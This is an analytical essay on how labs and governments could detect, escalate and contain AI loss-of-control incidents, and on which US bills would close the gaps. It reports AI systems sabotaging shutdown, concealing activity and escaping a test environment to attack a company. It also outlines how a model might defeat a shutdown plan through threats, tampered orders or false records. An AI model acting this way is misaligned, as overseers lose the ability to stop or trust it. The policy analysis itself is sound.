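*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit research institute RAND, divides the problem into detection, escalation and containment. According to the paper, labs do most of the detecting themselves, by testing models before release and monitoring them afterwards, and outsiders check little of this work. When staff see something alarming, they have no clear threshold for treating it as an emergency. Containment may then come too late, because the system may already control significant resources.

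RAND recommends that governments and labs agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Labs should write escalation protocols, practice them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Governments should track computing resources, consider compulsory incident reporting and protect employees who speak up.

Three US states have since passed reporting laws. But the main recommendations leave governments and labs to choose the threshold that RAND found missing, so an engineer who sees a strange log still has to guess whether it is serious enough to alert the chief executive.

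### A scale of warning signs

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, has tried to define the warning signs of loss of control more precisely. It ran two tabletop exercises on the subject, which showed that policymakers knew little about the consequences. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) borrow intelligence agencies' method of deciding in advance which observations would signal a threat and then watching for them.

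They list seven signs, including deception, unauthorized acquisition of resources, and attempts to avoid shutdown or correction, and found documented examples of each. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, tested whether models would let a computer shut down in the middle of a task. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 initial trials. Clearer instructions reduced the sabotage but didn't eliminate it in every model.

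IST combines the signs into a scale.

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs anywhere |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same sign |
| 3 | Several real incidents with a consistent pattern, or two signs in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, concealment, measurable harm |
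| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised and harm at scale |

The July attack on Hugging Face is hard to place on this scale. It began in a test, which suggests Level 1, but the agents hid some of their activity and harmed a real company, which suggests Level 4. The scale doesn't specify whether a case must meet all of a level's conditions.

The larger weakness is that no level specifies what action to take. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues left mitigation to later publications and did not say which level applies now. They also warn that by Level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale, and that an AI system may act faster than people can respond.

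### Apollo Research's limits on access

Apollo Research's playbook concentrates on what people can do beforehand. To find out what researchers mean by loss of control, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 relevant scenarios. Only 12 contained enough detail for an estimate of the economic damage. From these they derived three degrees:

- "Deviation" causes limited harm and is easy to contain.
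- "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell here.
- "Strict" loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity. The other four scenarios, which all ended in human extinction, fell here.

The threshold between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion in damage. The playbook takes this figure from a 2011 US government risk assessment and adjusts it for inflation. By that standard, the attack on Hugging Face was probably a deviation and so not a loss of control. The threshold may help a national government set priorities, but a lab that waited for that much damage before starting its emergency plan would start far too late. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

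The graph plots the scenarios by severity and by how hard the harm is to stop, but it uses the same dollar estimate for both. It therefore can't show a disaster that is severe but brief, or one that is mild but almost impossible to end. An emergency planner would treat those two cases very differently.

The playbook's practical advice doesn't depend on the graph. Researchers don't agree on which abilities would let a model escape control, or how advanced those abilities would have to be. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend limits on three things that people already decide: where a system is used, which tools and connections it has, and what it is allowed to do with them. For example, an agent that checks a hospital's drug stocks needs to read the stock records but may not need to place orders. If it does, the hospital could require a pharmacist to approve each one.

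These limits make a system less useful, and Stix and colleagues expect commercial and military competition to weaken them. More advanced systems might also persuade people to grant them more access. The researchers predict a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has enough access and ability that one malfunction or misaligned goal could lead to loss of control. They think an incident would then be very likely sooner or later.

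That conclusion depends on whether the risk falls over time. Suppose the chance of an incident is 1% each year. The chance of at least one in 50 years is:

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

If better safeguards halved the risk every year, the total chance would stay below 2% however long the period lasted. The argument is a good reason to keep improving safeguards, but it doesn't show that they must eventually fail.

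Despite its title, the playbook contains little about what to do once control is lost. It calls for emergency response plans that are easy to carry out, but doesn't include one.

### Gruetzemacher's graduated response

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out a framework that starts after control has been lost. It covers only catastrophic cases, in which an AI system is outside anyone's control and regaining control would be either "extremely costly" or "impossible". The costly cases need a response plan. Since no such plan is possible for the others, the only useful work is to make changes beforehand so that fewer cases are impossible. For instance, power stations could keep a physical shutdown that no software can override.

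Among the costly cases, Gruetzemacher separates accidents from systems that resist being stopped. In an accident, many companies' AI purchasing agents might trigger one another faster than anyone could intervene, without any of them resisting control. The remedy is a circuit-breaker, an automatic cut-off that is easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. If a system does resist, officials would take increasingly severe steps, each needing approval from a higher level of government, and keep each one in place until they had verified that the danger was over.

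| Severity of response | System that resists control | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: no major limits on critical infrastructure | Closer monitoring; isolate particular systems | Automatic cut-offs; compulsory human checks |
| Class 1: significant limits | Cut network connections and computing power; coordinate with other countries | Regulators order shutdowns across whole sectors |
| Class 2: widespread shutdown | Shut down power and industrial production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

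Even after officials stop the system, the emergency may start again if they restore the network while a working copy remains. Gruetzemacher therefore adds a stage for removing the threat before anyone relaxes the restrictions. The other three designs offer little on this stage.

The framework leaves out detection, verification and international coordination, as Gruetzemacher acknowledges. The gap in verification is the most serious, because the rest of the design relies on it. A Class 2 shutdown requires extremely high confidence that the threat is real. Officials may not get that quickly, because a theft, an escape and a badly configured test may look much the same in the first hours. They would also have to know whether the system was resisting them before choosing between a circuit-breaker and escalation.

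### The first 72 hours

Suppose that on a Saturday in December 2026, staff at a California lab find a copy of an unreleased model running on servers that an unknown customer has rented from a cloud company. Another copy is running on a hospital group's computers. Nobody is hurt, and nobody knows whether a thief took the model or it got out by itself.

| Time | Who has to act | Does anything oblige them to? | Do they have the power? |
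|---|---|---|---|
| Hours 0–2 | The lab | Mainly its own published promises | Yes, over its own computers |
| Hours 2–8 | The cloud provider | No AI law does | Usually, through its contract with the customer |
| Hours 2–12 | The hospital group | Its general duties to patients, but no AI law | Yes, over its own computers |
| Hours 12–24 | The state | It must review any incident report, but the lab may not owe one | Little, unless the governor proclaims an emergency |
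| Hours 12–48 | The federal government | No published plan does | It can investigate, but probably can't force a quick shutdown |
| Hours 24–72 | Foreign governments | No AI treaty does | Only on their own territory and under their own laws |

#### The lab

Someone at the lab has to decide whether to pause every other copy of the model, including those the lab's own engineers are using. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) combined labs' published frameworks and other public material to describe a typical developer. They found someone who could widen a model's use, but nobody who could restrict it or who was responsible for reporting an incident. Labs may have assigned these jobs privately. OpenAI's 30-minute rule now gives some of its teams the job of pausing a suspicious run, but a pause inside the company wouldn't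 affect copies outside it.

An organization can respond quickly on computers it controls. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during its own tests on July 28, then ended the tests and isolated the machines within an hour.

#### The cloud provider

The lab next has to persuade the cloud company to close a customer's account. Cloud contracts usually allow this in cases of abuse, but the company may want proof, and it may be the lab's competitor, because several large cloud companies also build frontier models. No AI law requires the cloud company to respond or to search for more copies. The lab may also hesitate to call, because doing so would reveal the escape and could expose the lab to lawsuits.

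The search could be difficult. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) explains that running a model takes much less computing power than training it. A copy could therefore run at many smaller and less visible sites.

#### The hospital group

SB 53 doesn't require the lab to warn victims, although the federal practices published in October advise it to. Once warned, the hospital group can disconnect its computers, but that might delay test results and force ambulances to go elsewhere. If it leaves them connected, the model might interfere with patient care. The managers can't weigh those risks unless the lab tells them what the model can do.

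#### The state

California's emergency office might hear nothing. Because nobody has been hurt, SB 53 would probably require a report only if the model had deceived the lab in the way the statute describes, and the lab would normally have 15 days to make it. The 24-hour deadline for imminent danger applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it wouldn't require a report in cases the 15-day rule doesn't cover.

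New York's and Illinois's laws, which take effect in January, would leave the same gap. The EU's code would require a report within five days, but only if the lab has signed the code and the code covers this model.

#### The federal government

The lab can voluntarily call NIST and the NSA. The FBI can investigate a break-in and ask a judge for a search warrant if it has enough evidence of a crime. A warrant would be easier to get if the FBI suspected a thief. The legal basis would be weaker if it became clear that no person had meant to break in, because the main hacking statute requires intent. The provider could still cooperate, and federal privacy law lets it give customer data to the government if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

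Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the provider refuses to switch the servers off, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly, and they would realistically have to go to court. Even if officials did cut the power, backup generators or batteries might keep the model running. In two recent events, data centers kept operating on their own backup power after losing their grid connection.

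The conclusion applies to a moderately dangerous system at a known location. Colgan and colleagues expect that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in an obvious national catastrophe. California's governor might also be able to act faster under the state's emergency powers, though a court could block this. An export order like the one Anthropic received in June would do little, because it restricts whom a company may give access to, and this model's new hosts are running it without anyone's permission.

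The White House would have to settle disagreements among agencies. RAND has been running a series of exercises called Day After AGI, in which participants play members of a National Security Council committee and recommend a response to an AI crisis. Those exercises can reveal hard choices, but they don't give anyone legal authority. CNAS (2025) found that the administration's AI Action Plan also left questions about authority open.

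#### Foreign governments

By the third day, investigators may find a copy of the model in another country. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which the United States has joined but China and Russia have not, requires members to keep a contact point open around the clock. But the convention was designed for help with investigations and evidence, and it doesn't oblige a government to shut down a model.

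Chatham House suggests that existing institutions could prepare procedures without waiting for a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. A UN office could draft procedures for cross-border incidents, although neither body could order a data center to switch off a model.

#### The all-clear

At hour 72 the known copies of the model may be shut down, but somebody still has to decide whether the hospital can reconnect and whether the lab can restart its research. No US AI law makes anyone responsible for that decision. The lab knows the model best, but it also loses the most money while it waits, so an outside check would be valuable.

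The lab could settle some of these questions now, without new legislation. It could agree with large cloud companies on whom to call and what proof they would accept, then rehearse the call on a weekend. *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios story, reports that OpenAI holds exercises in which teams discuss possible scenarios. But it also says AI companies' planning for a catastrophe focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, which wouldn't help a hospital on the first day.

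### Shutdown costs and false alarms

A shutdown can do more harm than the model it is meant to stop. Gruetzemacher expects a Class 2 response would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. Under the proposed rule, officials should choose a response only if the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage from the response.

That rule works if officials know the alarm is real. When they don't, they also have to consider how likely it is to be false. On average, a shutdown is worthwhile if:

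chance that the alarm is real × harm prevented > cost of the shutdown

Suppose a real escape would cause $50 billion in harm, and a prompt response would prevent all of it. If closing a large group of data centers costs $2 billion, closing them makes sense only when the chance of a real escape is above 4%. If pausing a single run costs $1 million, pausing it makes sense at any chance above 0.002%.

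Suppose a lab carries out 100,000 runs a year and one of them is a real escape. A detector that catches it and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others produces about 100 false alarms, so each alarm has about a 1% chance of being real. The lab should pause the run after every alarm, but nobody should close the data centers until an investigation has found more evidence of a real escape.

These numbers are invented, but they show why a plan needs several thresholds. Steps that cause little disruption can be automatic, while more disruptive ones need a person to review the evidence. Gruetzemacher likewise thinks circuit-breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would be so destructive. Under the framework, a circuit-breaker would also disconnect systems by default if someone tampered with it. That is safer against a runaway model, but it would let a human attacker cause a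 blackout by tampering with the breaker.

Gruetzemacher proposes making a shutdown less harmful by preparing for it, including by making supplies of food, medicine and power more secure. Leaders would then be more willing to order a shutdown when they had to. The same preparations would help after a war or a conventional cyberattack, which makes them easier to justify. Gruetzemacher calls such measures politically tractable, but reports that no country has acted on the research into feeding people after a global catastrophe.

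### A plan the model can read

A capable model might study the plan and work around it. Colgan and colleagues suggest that it could persuade or threaten the people who would order a shutdown, interfere with the computers that carry the order, or send false records to its operators. These failures could happen together, because a system resisting control would try to cause all of them.

Keeping alarm settings secret offers some protection, but a plan that depends on secrecy could fail after one leak. Gruetzemacher prefers measures that still work when the model knows about them. For example, restarting a power station might require two people to be physically present, and a model can't change that by reading about it. The lab and the cloud company could also agree to confirm a shutdown order in person.

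Gruetzemacher adds that visible preparations might deter a system from trying to take control. This is speculative because it assumes the system would weigh its chances much as a cautious human would. The framework itself includes the possibility that a model would take large risks anyway if it expected its developer to replace it soon.

Rehearsals have a related problem. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount that in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models behaved less covertly when they were aware of being tested. A model that cooperates in a drill may therefore not cooperate in an emergency. A drill can still show whether people respond properly and the switches work, especially if human experts play the part of the model.

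### When only prevention would work

Some researchers think planning for the worst cases is pointless. Gruetzemacher attributes this view to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argued in a 2025 book that a superintelligent AI would defeat any human attempt to stop it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a less extreme possibility raised by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Ball imagines "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Once enough existed, there might be no single company to call and no data center whose closure would stop them.

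The objection is right about cases that are impossible to reverse, and Gruetzemacher's framework has no response plan for those either. But nobody can be sure in the first hour whether a case is reversible. An agent that could become impossible to stop in a month may still be on only two sets of servers today, and a quick call to the cloud company might keep it there. In most of the detailed scenarios Apollo Research found, people could also eventually regain control.

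Planning could still make a disaster more likely if it gave a lab false confidence. A company might train a riskier model because it had an emergency team, even though the team had never stopped a model like it. US nuclear regulation requires an emergency plan in addition to a safe reactor, so an operator can't use a good evacuation plan to excuse a weak containment building. A lab could likewise give its emergency plan no weight when it decides whether a model is safe enough to train.

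## Which proposed laws would close the gaps, and what is said against them?

None of the proposals published by early December 2026 would clearly require a lab to have a complete contingency plan, and Congress has passed none of them. The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest, because it would require labs to keep the means to shut a model down and let federal officials order them to use it. The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill, would let a regulator set minimum standards for how labs prepare for incidents. Most of the other proposals would add requirements for disclosure, testing or permission, and one would ban the most advanced systems.

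### Wider reporting duties

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. OpenAI was the first major lab to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). The changes it requested would require labs to monitor models during training and evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

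That wording fits the attack on Hugging Face, and it applies even if no one is hurt. But it wouldn't necessarily cover a model that copied itself to a rented server or taught a customer to make a pathogen, because neither has to involve breaking into another company. The request is for monitoring, so what a lab had to report and how soon would depend on how legislators wrote the amendment.

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced a broader bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on July 23. It uses SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident, but would count theft of a model's weights and loss of control even if nobody was injured. Labs would have 72 hours to report an incident to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department.

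If this had been the law in July and OpenAI had recognized a loss of control on July 5, its report would have been due three days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the incident counted as one, because the bill doesn't define "loss of control" either.

The bill would also cover some rich startups that are exempt from the heavier duties in state law. It defines a "large" developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A startup with few customers but a model that is very expensive to develop could meet that test.

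*Congress moves at tech pace* points out that anyone could use the bill's confidential reporting channel, but that the bill doesn't protect workers who lose their jobs for using it. The commentary recommends restoring the whistleblower protections in an earlier draft of the bill.

Trahan is now rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The revisions include a rule on near misses, which could cover a case where an agent left its test environment but staff caught it before it reached another company. Trahan hasn't published the new text, so it isn't clear what would count as a near miss.

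A rule requiring labs to report near misses could overwhelm a small office. California alleges that OpenAI alone admitted to more than 80 loss-of-control incidents. If five labs each reported as many, officials would have more than 400 cases to review, most of them probably minor. They could accept a one-paragraph notice for most cases and ask for more only when several labs reported the same behavior. Behavior shared across labs is one of the main things a regulator could learn about from near misses, and no single lab would see the pattern.

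The Senate also has a bill from Mark Warner, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which aims to improve how the government tracks AI security and safety incidents. Better tracking would help officials notice an emergency, but they would still need the power to respond to it.

### Power to stop a dangerous model

The FRONTIER Act would give that power to the secretary of commerce. In the July text, an emergency order works as follows:

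1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The lab gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as officials serve it on the lab. It lasts up to 45 days. The lab has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days after that to hold it and decide.
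3. The secretary can then issue a final order, with written findings, for 90 days. Each renewal needs new findings.
4. The secretary must lift the order when the lab meets the conditions stated in it, or when the danger has passed.

An order could stop training and internal use as well as release. It would normally also cover models later trained on the suspended model's answers, so a lab couldn't avoid it through distillation. No US AI law now has a test for when a model is safe to switch back on, and the conditions for lifting an order would supply one. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and people who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

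The drawback of this speed is that a lab could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. The export controls on Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks, so a similar episode could end before a judge had reviewed it. The lab would get a hearing, but the secretary who issued the order would choose the hearing officer. The benefit is that a court couldn't easily let a lab restart a dangerous model during an emergency.

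The bill would also make these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose. Labs would know which rules applied, but if the commerce secretary wrongly refused to act, no other official could step in.

#### Audits and the people who run them

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, to hire a government-licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the company's safety practices were good enough. It would report at least every six months and have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary. Other large developers would need only an audit of whether they followed their own frameworks, according to the Foundation for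 American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*.

TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, objects that audits of this kind are subjective. The bill's own standard gives the objection some force. It calls a model's risk acceptable if the expected benefits outweigh it, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits but might cause a $1 trillion disaster:

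1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion (acceptable)

3% × $1 trillion = $30 billion (unacceptable)

No auditor can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance. A lab would also have a reason to hire the verifier with the most optimistic estimates.

The reply is that much of a verifier's work would be less subjective than this, such as checking whether alerts reached the right people and whether staff paused a run on time. The under secretary could revoke the license of a verifier that was too lenient. But the bill would protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the government would have to supervise them closely.

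The new regulator might not have the staff to do that. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill does too little to equip it. The bill establishes the office only through a one-sentence definition, under which the commerce secretary appoints the under secretary. The under secretary would then have 180 days to write three sets of rules, and could raise the computing threshold but never lower it, even if better training methods made smaller models dangerous.

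Outside verifiers are meant to supply some of the missing expertise, but there may not be enough of them. In *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that no independent private market for this work exists yet, so the government should do it first and hand it over gradually. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest labs would have up to a year to hire a verifier after officials licensed the first one able to take the work. Even if officials issued a license on the day the rules were due, the wait could be:

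180 days + 365 days = 545 days, or about 18 months

The rules on frameworks could matter more for emergencies. The bill and SB 53 both require a framework to cover how a lab identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but only the bill tells the regulator to set minimum requirements for that part. The under secretary could therefore make every large lab hold drills, set a time limit and name the person who can shut a model down. The bill doesn't guarantee any of this, and a regulator who was understaffed or friendly to the industry might ask for much less.

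#### The Senate draft and the SAFE AI Act

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a draft bill that takes a different approach (Stan, 2026, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*). It would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

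A duty of care would apply even to a lab that had promised nothing in its framework. A court might also decide that a careful lab would have an emergency plan, but probably only after an emergency at a lab without one. The power to block a release wouldn't cover models still in testing.

As of mid-September the senators had published no text, and they still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. That would partly address the worry that a regulator would lack expertise, because officials would learn how the models behave before they had to rule on one.

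In the House, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy announced another bill, the SAFE AI Act, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It was still an outline on November 19. On November 18, California published the recommendations that Newsom ordered after the July attack. They include mandatory safety standards set by the state.

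Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for risk managers, reviews state and federal proposals for emergency shutdowns from the week it was published. It warns that the proposals don't define the triggers and that the labs' shutdown controls may never have been tested. Legislators can fix both problems when they write the bills. They could, for instance, require each lab to show once a year how long it takes to stop every copy of a model under its control.

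#### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation on November 30. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists its main parts:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally;
- independent safety tests, with government power to block an unsafe model;
- outside evaluators who work inside the company with "employee-like access";
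- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to build its successor;
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it develops its models further.

This resembles licensing more than the FRONTIER Act does, because a lab would have to satisfy someone before it moved to the next stage. The waiting period targets a danger that other proposals mostly address through disclosure. It has the same purpose as Anthropic's 14-day wait, but would give evaluators two or three months to look for hidden flaws. All five measures apply before a failure, and none would settle who acts once a model has escaped.

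David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. A company with billions of dollars can pay for evaluators and wait 90 days, while a smaller rival may run out of money. Politicians may also trust a company that asks for regulation and let it write the details.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an earlier draft bill that Anthropic shared privately with members of Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could halt a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of catastrophe. The draft would also override some state laws. Critics can point out that Anthropic, which had lost two products to a government order in June, would benefit from these limits.

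OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal framework drew similar criticism. Khan (2026) noted in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the evaluator in the blueprint couldn't block a release.

Still, the charge of capture doesn't show that a particular rule is bad. The framework behind Anthropic's draft covers only developers of very large models with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly research spending, so most startups would be exempt. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* quotes a post in which President Trump made almost the opposite complaint, that strong regulation would drive the industry's leaders "into oblivion and bankruptcy". That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the same rules would protect those leaders from competition.

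A better safeguard against capture is to keep the companies from setting the standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate in September to let the government set binding standards and to require independent audits. Amodei's plan is compatible with that, but much would depend on who wrote the thresholds.

### A compulsory off switch

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) deals most directly with an emergency. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules requiring covered companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut down the whole system.

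If the department found that a serious incident had occurred, it could order a company to take any of these steps. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order, which inspectors would then verify. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while the department decided.

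Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue:

$20 billion ÷ 365 ≈ $55 million a day; $20 million ÷ $55 million ≈ 36%

The company would lose more than a third of its revenue for as long as it refused, whereas SB 53's maximum fine for a violation is less than the company takes in every half hour.

Together, the two House bills touch on most of what a contingency plan has to settle.

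| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Decision-maker | Secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | Secretary of commerce |
| Action | Proportionate steps, up to a full shutdown | Suspend or restrict training, internal use or release |
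| Notification | Lab reports within 15 days; after an order, it warns users | Lab reports within 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Rehearsal | Not required | Not required, but the regulator could add it |

Both bills specify what the government can do, but neither specifies who at the lab acts before the government learns of a problem. Under the Kill Switch Act, the government may not learn of it for some time, because a lab has 15 days to report. The power to order a shutdown also comes late, because the department can't use it based on a warning alone.

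The bill's definition of an incident is another weakness. It covers loss of control, sabotage of a shutdown, concealment from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage, but only if the event occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI took responsibility for that attack.

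A lawyer could argue that the agents were outside the test once they left its environment. Some of the earlier activity also took place in training, which may not count as testing. The exclusion has the same sensible purpose as SB 53's exception for evaluations. Legislators could limit the exclusion to behavior that stays inside the test.

Some critics worry that a shutdown rule would slow innovation. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), a CNBC interview republished by Lieu's office, Lieu replies that the bill wouldn't change how companies build models and compares it to crash testing for cars. A false alarm could be expensive, but the bill directs the department to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and steps short of a shutdown, such as slowing a model down or moving customers to an earlier version.

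#### Models that nobody can switch off

Open-weight models are a harder problem, because their developers can't recall them. A strict law for closed models might push customers toward open-weight ones, including Chinese models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and leave the government with less control.

Lieu concedes that the Kill Switch Act as written wouldn't affect open-weight models, which he calls "a difficult problem". But closed models from American labs carried out the July attacks, and an off switch would work on those. The FRONTIER Act could do slightly more about open-weight models. It lists publishing weights among the changes that may require a new risk assessment, and an emergency order could stop a developer from publishing them. Once the weights were public, officials would have to rely on protecting likely targets.

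Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would ask NIST to develop ways to discover AI agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler announced it in September. WLRN describes the results as guidelines, so they would help only to the extent that organizations adopted them.

### A ban on superintelligence

Companion bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, would permanently ban "artificial superintelligence". The bill summary quoted by WLRN defines this as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or AI capable of dominating humans, for example by overthrowing the US government.

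According to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the plan would also require companies to pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process was running. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would write safety rules and review models. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Both bills are in committee.

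The temporary pause would cover much more than superintelligence. Its threshold matches the EU's, which is lower than the states', so it would cover models that the states don't regulate. The permanent ban would be hard to apply because officials would have to decide when a system met the definition of superintelligence. A model may prove theorems better than any mathematician and still fail at tasks a child finds easy. The second half of the definition, which concerns whether a model could overthrow a government, is closer to the real danger, but testing for that ability is hardly practical.

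Casar argues that slowing down isn't enough: "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." An emergency plan is no use after an irreversible disaster, and a ban is the only proposal here that tries to rule out AI that humans can't control. A ban also doesn't depend on anyone noticing the danger in time.

Amodei answers that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because democracies "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". An American law can't stop Chinese labs, and if they continued while American labs waited, the world might get superintelligence anyway, built by companies that answer to the Chinese government. American officials would also know less about the technology and have less influence over how others used it.

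Amodei's objection is a serious one to a permanent ban by one country, but it is much weaker against a rule on reporting incidents, which would take a lab almost no time to follow. Some safety rules would even protect the American lead. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing American models' weights, and suggests that Congress make companies fix this before they train stronger models. Wiblin also thinks tighter controls on chip exports would strengthen the American position in negotiating a treaty. Most of Amodei's objection would not apply to a ban that China had agreed to and inspectors could verify, but nobody has negotiated one yet.

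### A pact among the labs

The legislators behind the three state laws, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, have asked the labs not to wait for Congress. On September 4, they called for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework, which the labs would negotiate with each other and outsiders would verify. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), the legislators expect AI to advance faster than governments can act, but don't see the framework as a replacement for legislation.

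A pact could reassure labs that want to slow down but fear being overtaken, because none would fall behind if they all slowed together. Eight days after the three legislators made their proposal, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed.

However, labs would find it easier to agree to a pact in public than to sign a contract. A lab that left the pact would face bad publicity but no fine, and it would gain the most by leaving when the others had slowed down the most. Competitors who agree to limit their output may also break antitrust law, though Congress could grant an exemption. Verification would also be difficult, because the labs keep their best models private and would have to let inspectors see how much computing power they were using and what they were using it for.

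The pact is about pace, so it wouldn't by itself provide an emergency plan, but the same negotiations could produce one. For example, labs could agree to warn each other within an hour of an escape, which would require no legislation and place little burden on them.

### A federal ceiling or a federal floor

Much of the fight in Congress is about what would happen to state laws. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. That draft would have pre-empted state laws on AI model development for three years. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called this a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling".

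Suppose federal law gave labs 72 hours to report an incident, and New York then required a report within 24. With a federal ceiling, New York's rule would have no effect. With a federal floor, labs would have to meet the 24-hour deadline in New York, and the 72-hour deadline would replace California's 15-day one.

The July bill would bar states from setting stricter rules than its own on disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The bill is narrower than the June draft, but this limit on states has no expiration date. States could still enforce general laws, so California could probably go on suing OpenAI for public nuisance. On a plain reading, a state could also require an off switch, because that isn't disclosure, an audit or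 a report.

State attorneys general could request incident reports and sue labs that broke the federal rules. If the US attorney general then sued over the same violations, the state's case would stop while the federal one continued.

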